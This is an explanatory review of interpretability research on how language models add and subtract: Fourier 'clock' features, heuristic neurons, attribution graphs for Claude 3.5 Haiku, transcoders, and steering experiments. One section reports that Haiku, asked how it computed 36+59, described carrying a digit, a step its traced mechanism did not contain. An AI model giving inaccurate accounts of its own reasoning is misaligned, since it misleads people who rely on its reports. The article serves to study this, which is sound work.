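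But the neurons share one formula, and together they carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron picks out a group of candidates that includes the answer, and the groups for different frequencies overlap most at the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to distinguish the answer clearly grows only with the logarithm of n. They found this kind of solution in several architectures with one to four layers.

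These networks learned only remainders, so Llama-3-8B may work differently. Still, they show that classifying neurons individually and treating them as an unordered collection cannot rule out an algorithm. The algorithm lies in the relationships between the neurons, such as the rule that the favoured answer is s+t, and the classification does not record these relationships.

Labels for properties of the result also don't explain how the model combined the operands. In Naganna and colleagues' study, the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B received more than four times as many of these labels as labels for properties of a single operand. As with the Clock algorithm, adding separate contributions from the two operands is not enough to find a remainder of a+b. So if a neuron in a plain MLP like GPT-J's is active exactly when a+b has remainder 3 after division by 5, earlier components must already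 have combined the operands.

The same neuron can also be described in different ways. Baeumel and colleagues examined the neurons in Llama-3-8B that best distinguished the digits in each column. One neuron in their hundreds group was active for results from 900 to 999. That fits the range heuristic on Nikankin and colleagues' list, but it also means that the hundreds digit is 9. Another neuron, in the units group, responded to even results. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits. They looked at only 20 neurons per group in each layer and judged the patterns by eye, so this reinterpretation is plausible but not established.

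Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose categories people can recognize, which may not match the model's own divisions. They also limit their conclusion to models that put several digits in one token, since a model that reads single digits might more easily learn a column-by-column method. They suggest that the 9% of neurons without labels might also count as part of the bag if we could understand their patterns. This is less satisfactory, because a theory is hard to refute if it can count neurons as part of the bag whether or not they fit its categories.

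A sharper test would replace each neuron's activity with the value its label predicts and count how many problems the model still solves. For example, a neuron labeled "result between 150 and 180" would be set to a fixed level for results in that range and to zero otherwise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their periodic formulas for GPT-J's neurons this way. If simple labels did as well as those formulas on the same neurons and problems, with no more adjustable parameters, the case for a bag of separate rules would be much stronger.

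## Tracing the rough-size and last-digit pathways in an attribution graph

The bag-of-heuristics labels do not record which neurons drive which others. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing such connections and applied it to 36+59 in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests the addition mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the same mechanism in other kinds of text.

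### Replacing MLP layers with features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons can be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with its own units, which they call features. For layer ℓ, it computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

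Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP's output. W and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. In the second line, a feature in layer 5 can contribute to the outputs of layer 5 and all later layers. Models often repeat a signal through many layers, which keeps it strong, and one cross-layer feature can replace all of these copies.

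Transcoder training penalizes both differences from the real MLP outputs and feature activity, so most features stay at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

### From features to a graph

Simply swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs changes the model too much, because small errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer research model, the swapped version made the same top prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The test left out easy cases, where the original was right with at least 80% confidence.)

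To study a single prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values the original model had on that prompt. They also add a constant correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the output it replaces. The resulting model's output matches the original's exactly, but it would do so even if the features were poor, because the corrections make up any difference.

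With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the corrections. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph:

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues scale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. They then multiply the sizes along each path from a node to the answer and add up the products to get the node's influence. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. Hundreds can still remain, so they group similar features by hand into "supernodes", the boxes in the published diagrams.

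### Near 92 and ending in 5

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" token on a grid, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for a combination of last digits appears as regularly spaced dots.

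The simplified graph has two main pathways, which run in parallel:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Property of an operand | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Lookup table: both operands | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Property of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The rough-size and last-digit pathways both feed into late features for sums ending in 95, and these features promote the answer. The more detailed diagram also includes a third pathway of intermediate precision.

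The rough size and the last digit are enough to identify the sum because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. In general, if the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is the true sum. With an estimate of 90, 85 and 95 would be equally near, and with an estimate of 88, the nearest would be 85, which is 10 too low.

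No step in this account adds 1 to the tens column, but the rough-size pathway has to supply the information that a carry would provide. The tens digits of 36 and 59 only narrow the sum to between 80 and 98, so with a last digit of 5 it could be 85 or 95. The midpoint of that range is 89, which is closer to 85 than to the correct answer, 95. The rough-size pathway must therefore distinguish 36 from 30. If it places each operand within 2 of its true value, the total error is at most 4, and 95 is still the closest number ending in 5.

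"Near 92" is a hand-made label for features of varying width, so the graph does not directly measure how precise the estimate is. Haiku got all the two-digit sums right, which suggests that its combined size signals are precise enough for this range.

### Why the graph needs lookup-table features

It might seem that an "ends in 5" feature could read the operands directly. But a feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues show that this rules out detecting a total in one step. Suppose the first operand x contributes p(x) to the feature's input and the second operand y contributes q(y), measured so that the feature fires when the total is positive. Then

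[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature fires for 1+4 and 2+3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires for 1+3 or 2+4, whose totals are 4 and 6. They call this the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup-table feature avoids the problem by responding to only one combination of last digits, such as 6 and 9. An "ends in 5" feature can then receive input from the 6-and-9 feature, the 7-and-8 feature and so on. The weights between features in Haiku show these connections across the whole range of two-digit sums, not just in the graph for 36+59.

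The constraint also applies to the lookup features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the 6-and-9 feature as responding to the two endings in either order. But if a feature reads the operands in one step and fires for both 6+9 and 9+6, it must also fire for 6+6 or 9+9. So either the description is slightly oversimplified or an earlier step has already combined some information.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder. Models with gated MLPs, such as Llama 3, may not need lookup features, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. Suppose one sum is positive when the first operand is 1 and negative when it is 2, and the other is positive when the second operand is 4 and negative when it is 3. The product is then positive for 1+4 and 2+3, which both equal 5, and negative for 1+3 and 2+4.

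### Turning the pathways down

The graph describes the repaired imitation, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. They multiplied the activity of one group of features at a time by −1 and kept the attention weights fixed. Setting features to zero often has too little effect in such experiments, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

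| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First operand ends in 6 | Last-digit pathway weakens, "near 92" stays mostly intact, answer becomes 98 |
| Second operand ends in 9 | Answer becomes 91 |
| Rough sizes of the operands | Rough-size pathway weakens, last-digit pathway is unaffected |
| Lookup table for 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider band |

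The results are good evidence that the pathways are largely separate. The new answers are harder to explain. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain why the model answered 98 after losing the 6, since 9+9 ends in 8, but not why it answered 91 after losing the 9, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology. The experiment shows that these features help determine the last digit, but not what determines it without them.

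The answer 98 also fits poorly with a literal estimate of 92, since 88 is closer. The remaining size signals must have favoured either a value above 93, the midpoint between 88 and 98, or numbers in the nineties specifically. The features of intermediate precision might do this.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment was also nearly guaranteed. With attention fixed, turning down a feature almost has to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the graph's edges are computed from the same weights that carry the effect. The effects on later features and on the final answer are the informative results.

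### The same features in tables and journal references

Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text for other places where the 6-and-9 feature was active. In a table of astronomical measurements, with periods lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table where costs rose from $26,880 to $35,820. The increase is about 9 thousand, so the 35 at the start of the new figure is roughly 26+9.

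The most revealing case is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and the model again has to add 9 and 6 to get the last digit. The graph for this case contained five features that also appeared in the graphs for plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

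When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 features with 9-and-9 features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports the labels more strongly than the suppression results do, because the new last digit matches the labels: 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8. It also shows that the model uses these features in prompts that don't look like arithmetic. How a journal reference triggers addition, and how the model selects the numbers to add, remain unexplained.

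The result of a lookup can feed into a further calculation. Given the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. In the graph, the features for 4+5 push towards the answer 9 by default. But features that recognize the type of expression also let the 4+5 features activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues think this graph suggests a general strategy, in which the same lookup features are used in many calculations and the context determines what happens to their output.

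### The model's explanation of its method

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, with parallel pathways and no carrying step.

They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably teach the school method. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights until its predictions are right, and this process doesn't require the resulting mechanism to match the explanation.

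The model's written explanation is partly accurate, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The case against the rest depends on how complete the graph is, because a carrying step could in principle be hidden in the corrections or among the pruned nodes, though the experiments give no sign of one. Either way, the explanation is not reliable evidence of how the model calculated the answer.

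### What the graph leaves out

Haiku's transcoder has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged over general text. The part it fails to reconstruct appears in a graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so researchers can't trace them back.

Errors also accumulate along a chain. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its repaired imitation in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they agreed less over the following layers. Claims about neighbouring features are therefore safer than claims about a long path from the operands to the answer.

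Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can't explain why "=" attends to the operands. This matters less for addition than for some other tasks, since the interesting part of the calculation seems to happen in the MLPs. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature active at option B, but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

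Labels and groupings depend on human judgement. The researchers at first mistook a 6-and-9 feature for an "ends in 5" feature when working only from examples of text, and found the error only because addition let them check every case. They also chose their case studies from successes, and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping in *ADAG*. Their method groups units that depend on the same parts of the prompt and promote the same answers, and a language model then writes a description of each group. To score each description, a second model uses it to predict the group's behaviour. This makes the descriptions easier to check, although the researchers still choose the number of groups. They applied the method to 10,000 addition prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a scale at which grouping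 by hand would be impractical.

### Are the features just neurons?

A transcoder that imitates the MLPs perfectly on ordinary text might still calculate the outputs differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the transcoder could rely on shortcuts or memorization that fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to also train it to match the MLPs' Jacobians, which describe how each output changes when each input changes slightly.

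Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for open models and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a near-copy if its input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers, these near-copies often accounted for about half of all feature activity.

The neuron copies also resembled the original MLP's computation more closely than the other features did. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone scored about the same, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained transcoders from different random weights. In all but the largest transcoder, most of the features that reappeared were neuron copies.

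They also looked for features corresponding to the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. In one of the three transcoders they tested for this layer, 87 of the 131,072 features wrote to the same directions as these neurons, and 63 of those closely matched a neuron's output weights.

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
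| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, removing the 63 features left accuracy at 75.2%, but removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. Assuming that both tests removed the features at the same strength, the other 24 seem to hold backup information that matters only once the 63 are gone. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the 24 are artifacts of training.

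These findings do not directly undermine the Haiku graph, because almost all the transcoders in the study imitated one layer at a time. The only two cross-layer transcoders were for models with 1 and 2 billion weights. In those two, the features that relied most on cross-layer connections were the least like neurons, which is preliminary evidence that these connections do not reflect the original computation. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Haiku, because its weights are not public.

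### The addition features in an open model

If many features are neurons, it should be possible to find the addition features without a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's top answers on each prompt, then measured how well that contribution separated sums with a given property from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is chance, and 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation.

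For every last digit from 0 to 9, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron that scored 0.9 or higher, or 0.1 or lower. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995. Neurons for the tens digit had noisier patterns, and they suggest that these neurons may track the approximate total instead. That would match the rough-size pathway in Haiku.

As a check, they looked for neurons that contributed according to the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one clear case for 2 and one for 5, and none for numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7. By contrast, a probe can read remainders modulo 3 almost perfectly from the embeddings of the closely related Llama-3-8B. The model apparently has information about these remainders that no individual neuron uses much for addition.

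The study confirms that an open model has neurons for the last digit of the sum and probably for its rough size. It did not look for lookup-table neurons, so it leaves open whether Llama needs that intermediate step. One could test this by scoring how well each neuron separates sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 from other sums that end in 5. A lookup-table neuron would separate them, but a neuron that detects the last digit of the sum would not.

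## Judging whether the accounts of addition conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and Nikankin and colleagues' *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* have titles that seem to conflict. Both papers study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the apparent conflict. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adds a third account, in which separate pathways handle the sum's rough size and last digit. Applying all three accounts to the same neuron shows how much they disagree.

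### One neuron, three descriptions

Imagine a neuron that fires whenever a+b ends in 5. It fires for 36+59 and 37+58, but not for 36+58.

On the rotation account, this neuron reads the sum's position on the circle with period 10. Its input could be

cos(36° × (a + b − 5))

which is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and −1 for sums ending in 0. If the neuron has a threshold of 0.9, it fires only for sums ending in 5.

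Nikankin and colleagues would label the same neuron with a digit pattern, "the result's ones digit is 5", if its output raises the logits of 5, 15, 25 and so on. In an attribution graph, it would appear partway along the last-digit pathway. It would receive input from lookup-table features for 6 and 9 or for 7 and 8, and would feed into features for exact sums such as 95.

All three descriptions can be true at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to each neuron's input before its nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues recorded the neuron's activity after that function. A threshold turns a smooth wave into a yes-or-no pattern, so the same neuron can follow a cosine in the first measurement and a simple rule in the second.

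The accounts differ on how the model combines the two operands into a sum. For example, ten ordered pairs of last digits, from 0+5 to 9+6, give a sum ending in 5. A lookup table uses different features for different pairs, while a rotation handles all ten with the same few products of cosines and sines.

### Predictions that differ

A researcher could test that difference by disabling whatever combines the 6 and the 9 in 36+59, then giving the model 37+58. If the model uses a lookup table, it should still get the second sum right, because other features handle 7 and 8. If it uses rotation, it should do worse on the second sum too. The bag of heuristics gives no clear prediction, because its labels don't specify how the operands combine.

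The accounts also differ on which features should exist. Haiku has features for answers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and periodic functions describe these poorly. Suppose a neuron reads only a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and fires for 95 and for 950 to 959 but not for 50. Because 50 and 950 share the same point on all four circles, only the helix's linear part can separate them, so the neuron must respond more strongly to larger numbers. But 95 and 195 also share all four points, so a neuron that fires for 95 must also fire for 195, even though 195 doesn't start with 95.

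This doesn't refute Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted their helix to operands below 100. One could also add waves with other periods, such as 1,000, but a formula with enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a finite set of numbers. Saying that a model uses waves is therefore informative only if a few waves are enough.

A range heuristic raises the same issue. If a neuron responds equally to every result from 150 to 180 and to nothing else, its response has sharper edges than a sum of a few waves would produce. Recording the neuron's input as well as its output would show whether the neuron's own threshold creates those edges or the input already has them.

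### What each group claims

The groups themselves allow for each other's accounts. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features "only a partial view" of arithmetic in pretrained models. They argue that many other features are involved, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. On this view, heuristic neurons could use the circles as inputs for detecting their patterns.

Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm "could be one method of an ensemble". They note that even one-layer transformers trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms, and that models of different sizes may do so too. Anthropic's researchers call the approaches complementary. In Haiku, they found many of the heuristics from the "bag of heuristics" account and traced the connections between them.

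The remaining dispute is over what counts as an algorithm. Simple neurons can jointly carry out an algorithm, as long as they share a procedure for combining the operands. If the model has learned each combination of operands separately, the periodic patterns may describe its outputs without explaining how it produces them.

### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B

The best evidence that these descriptions can fit together comes from a May 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps after another. The model answers "six months after August" by computing 6+8=14 and then converting 14 to February.

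Its errors already point that way. If the model moved around a circle of months, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But when the answer fell within the same year, the model was always right, and when it fell in a later year, accuracy dropped to 55%. Hours showed a similar drop, from 100% to 61%. (The questions went up to two full cycles ahead, so some of the drop may come from larger numbers.)

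Feucht and colleagues then located the calculation in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately by swapping a few directions at the last token. Just after it, their success rate for changing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the answer instead. A circle of months became readable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the sum.

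Patching worked in both directions. Copying the relevant part of the vector from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Across the three kinds of question, such patches produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time. The reverse patches, into an addition prompt, came from questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October". They still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

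These patches sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The error also fits the periods of the model's circles (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), which all divide 100.

The same neurons serve all these tasks. Of the 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter for addition, 16 also met the threshold for months and 15 for weekdays. For hours, 26 neurons met it, all but one of them from the same 28. The table shows accuracy on questions up to one cycle ahead:

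| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in that MLP | The 28 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

Two of the 28 neurons have period 2 and closely resemble the neuron we imagined. One fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other fires only when two even numbers give an even sum. We could call them Fourier neurons with period 2, heuristics for odd and even results, or entries in a small lookup table for parity. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. We would expect that under all three accounts, so the experiment confirms what the neurons do but isn't evidence for one account over the others.

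### Steering other tasks with circles from addition

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the circles themselves control the answer. They trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of a sum for each period, using only addition prompts. Then they used the probes' directions to change the sum inside other tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, which lies at 252° on the circle with period 10. To get June instead of July, they moved the point to 216°, the position of 6, and made matching changes on the other circles. For a target n′ and period T, the new coordinates were

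[α r cos(2πn′/T), α r sin(2πn′/T)]

where r is the point's original distance from the centre and α sets the strength of the edit.

On average, this moved probability to the intended month, weekday or hour. Probes trained without any months could steer questions about months, which is strong evidence that the tasks share these directions. But the researchers needed a tenfold edit (α = 10), and success varied between prompts. The edit could steer "seven months after January" to most targets but largely failed on "three months after January".

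An edit that large can push the model into states it does not normally reach. The result shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they normally do so alone. By contrast, swapping the 16 learned directions between addition prompts had worked almost every time at ordinary strength. The six circles take up fewer than 16 directions, so the learned set may hold information that the steering left unchanged.

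The weekday results fit less well, because patching worked best when Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, and they don't assume their findings hold for models other than Llama-3.1-8B.

### A model that resists Fourier steering

Work on a newer model shows why that caution is sensible. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. Instead of assuming that the model uses circles, they searched for whatever directions controlled its answer, using the same method as Feucht and colleagues, distributed alignment search:

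1. Run the model on a base prompt, such as "17+14=", and a donor prompt, such as "36+59=". Store the vectors h and h(d) at the last position before the answer, after layer 43 of 48.
2. Choose a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, and swap only the part of the vector that lies along them: h′ = h + R(Rᵀh(d) − Rᵀh).
3. Continue the run and measure how much probability the model gives to the donor's answer, 95.
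4. Adjust R to raise that probability, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and repeat with thousands of other pairs.

With 22 directions, the swap produced the donor's complete answer for about 83% of sums in text and 75% of sums in images. Juan and colleagues then measured how much of this control came from directions resembling Fourier features, and they ran the same tests on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma4-12B-it |
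|---|---|---|
| Fourier steering makes the intended value the top prediction | 52% | about 5%, near chance |
| Share of the full effect from the 11 most Fourier-like directions | 84% | 23% |
| Average overlap of those 11 directions with the Fourier features | 13.1% | 2.6% |

Gemma does have visible circles. When Juan and colleagues coloured its vectors by the last digit of the result, a ring began to form at layer 35 and was clear by layer 38. But steering along such circles failed at every layer and position they tried, so the failure probably wasn't due to a poor choice of location. The 11 least Fourier-like directions, half of the set, recovered only 7% of the effect on their own, and the full effect appeared only when both halves were changed together.

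The second row of the table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because 11 directions made up more than two-thirds of Llama's full set of 16, compared with half in Gemma. Even in Llama, these directions overlapped with the Fourier features by only 13%, so the circles can't account for all of the 84%. The steering result is clearer evidence of a difference, but we can't infer the cause from it because the models differ in tokenization, size and training.

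### The same sum in text and in an image

Even within Gemma, directions that work for one kind of input may not work for another. Juan and colleagues learned directions from sums in text and used them on the same sums drawn as images, where they recovered only 30% of the effect of directions learned from images. When used on text, the directions learned from images recovered 60% of the effect of those learned from text.

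They then fitted a single rotation and rescaling to translate changes in one set of coordinates into the other. On sums they had held out, this raised recovery to 79% from text to images and 95% from images to text. Random rotations recovered almost nothing. The two formats therefore arrange numbers in much the same way but along different directions. (This rotation is unrelated to the Clock algorithm.)

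Much of the control that the search found came from directions that choose the first digit the model writes. When Juan and colleagues removed the nine dimensions that the unembedding uses to tell digits apart, success on text addition fell from 82.6% to 0.8%. Removing nine random dimensions left it at 63.4%.

The 13 remaining directions affected the second digit. The researchers took the nine digit-writing directions from a problem with the answer 52 and the other 13 from one with the answer 57. Across addition and subtraction in both formats, the model then wrote the equivalent of 57 in 69% of cases, so Gemma had evidently worked out the second digit before writing the first. The 13 directions held a similar arrangement of numbers when the model only had to repeat a number, so they seem to store the number it is about to write, however it got there, and don't show how Gemma adds.

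The same division between current and later digits also appeared in Ministral-3-14B, but the full set of learned directions gave the donor's complete answer for only about 30% of additions.

### What to check before extending an explanation

Extending the Clock account to a new model first requires an intervention that works on new sums at roughly the strength the model itself uses. Finding circles is not enough, because Gemma has circles, but editing them fails to control the model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B meets the requirement only in part, because the edits were ten times the model's own strength and succeeded 52% of the time.

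The explanation must then cover the step from operands to sum. Steering the sum after layer 18 can't test that step, because the model has already added by then. The test with 36+59 and 37+58 would help explain it by distinguishing a shared procedure from a table of pairs. Researchers should run this test on several pairs of last digits, because a model could use a table for common pairs and a more general method for the rest.

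Tokenization affects what an account of addition must explain. If a model produces 95 as a single token, the account only has to explain how that token gets the highest logit. Gemma produces one digit at a time, so an account of Gemma must explain how it gets the 9 right, including any carry, and how it keeps the 5 until the next forward pass. Until someone has shown this, the mechanism found in Llama-3.1-8B is a hypothesis about Gemma, even though both models answer 95.

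## Extending the account to subtraction

Addition gives the same answer in either order, but 59−36 is 23 and 36−59 is −23. A model that subtracts must therefore keep track of which number came first. It may also have to borrow from the next column and write a minus sign.

In 59−36, neither column needs to borrow, since 9−6 = 3 and 5−3 = 2. For 36−59, the method taught in school is to swap the numbers, subtract to get 23 and put a minus sign in front. Without the swap, the ones column must borrow 10, which gives 16−9 = 7. The tens column has then lost 1, and 3−1−5 is −3, so it must borrow too, which gives 7. The digits now read 77, but the 100 borrowed for the tens column still has to be subtracted, which makes the answer negative, 77−100 = −23.

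If a model uses circles, it has to subtract the second angle instead of adding it:

| Period | 59−36 | Remainder | 36−59 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 324° − 216° = 108° | 3 | 216° − 324° = −108° = 252° | 7 |
| 100 | 212.4° − 129.6° = 82.8° | 23 | 129.6° − 212.4° = −82.8° = 277.2° | 77 |

The circles also give 77 for 36−59, because they have no place for the unpaid borrow. The identities for subtracting angles show what would have to change:

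cos(α−β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β
sin(α−β) = sin α cos β − cos α sin β

These are the same four products as in addition, with the second sign in each line reversed. Swapping the operands reverses the sine but does not change the cosine. So 23 and 77 have the same cosine on every circle, and a model could turn 77 into 23 by reversing the sines if it could detect that the result was negative.

A last-digit pathway has the same problem. Adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9 always gives a number that ends in 5, but 66−59 ends in 7 while 36−59, which is −23, ends in 3. For subtraction, the pathway also needs information about which number is larger.

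Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from problems without this difficulty. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. used only problems with results of 0 or more, and Baeumel et al. used problems with three-digit results and no borrowing. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a−23 with a at least 23, and their helix kept 95% of the real vector's effect in GPT-J. This is good evidence that the model represents the first operand the same way in addition and subtraction, but it is little evidence of how the model combines the operands, and the test didn't cover negative results.

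### The missing minus sign

Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested subtraction with negative as well as positive answers. They gave eight pretrained models from four families problems whose operands were each a single token. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 got 2,000 problems with numbers up to 999. Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which split numbers into single digits, got only 90 problems with numbers up to 9. The first number was larger in half the problems and smaller in the other half. Each problem appeared in five prompt formats that asked for a boxed answer, and the models could write up to 20 tokens.

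Nearly all the models did well when the first number was larger, but most failed almost completely when it was smaller. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and the 70-billion-weight Llama were close to perfect when the result was positive but got fewer than 5% of the problems right when it was negative. OLMo-2-32B got more than 99% of additions right but only about 56% of subtractions.

The researchers then scored the negative problems again, ignoring the minus sign. The table shows accuracy on these problems in percent. The last column is for versions of the models with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses:

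| Model | No examples | Ignoring the sign | Five examples | Ignoring the sign | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
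| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, "right number, missing sign" describes only the two OLMo models well. Five of the eight models got fewer than half of the problems right even when the sign was ignored, so they were also making other errors. With five examples, the description fits almost every model.

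The wording of the prompts may partly explain the missing minus signs. At least three of the five formats use the word "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 36 and 59 is 23. But the models also left out the sign when the researchers rewrote the problems in the form −59+36, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What examples and instruction tuning repaired

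Solved examples in the prompt mostly helped the models get the size right. When the sign also had to be correct, accuracy rose substantially in only two models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-13B, and fell in four. With ten examples, Gemma-2-9B got the size right 99.6% of the time but never wrote a correct negative answer, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the sign included dropped from 64.4% to 15.1%. Jobanputra and colleagues describe the gains as modest and inconsistent, but we think this is too favorable. We would expect this pattern if most of the examples had positive answers, since the model would copy a format without minus signs. Using only examples with negative answers would test this explanation.

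Instruction-tuned models got 88% to 100% right. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from problems with negative answers in the tuning data, and they found such problems in OLMo 2's data. But the instruction-tuned models could write up to 500 tokens, against 20 for the pretrained ones, so they could compare the numbers in writing before answering. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether tuning changed the calculation inside a single forward pass. Testing that would require making the tuned models answer immediately.

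### A sign that a probe can read

The models' internal vectors did contain information about the sign. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of three models to predict whether the result was positive or negative. The probes scored 100% on Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The first two scores could reflect memorization because there were only 90 single-digit problems. However, probes on those two models also reached 99.6% and 99.9% on longer numbers.

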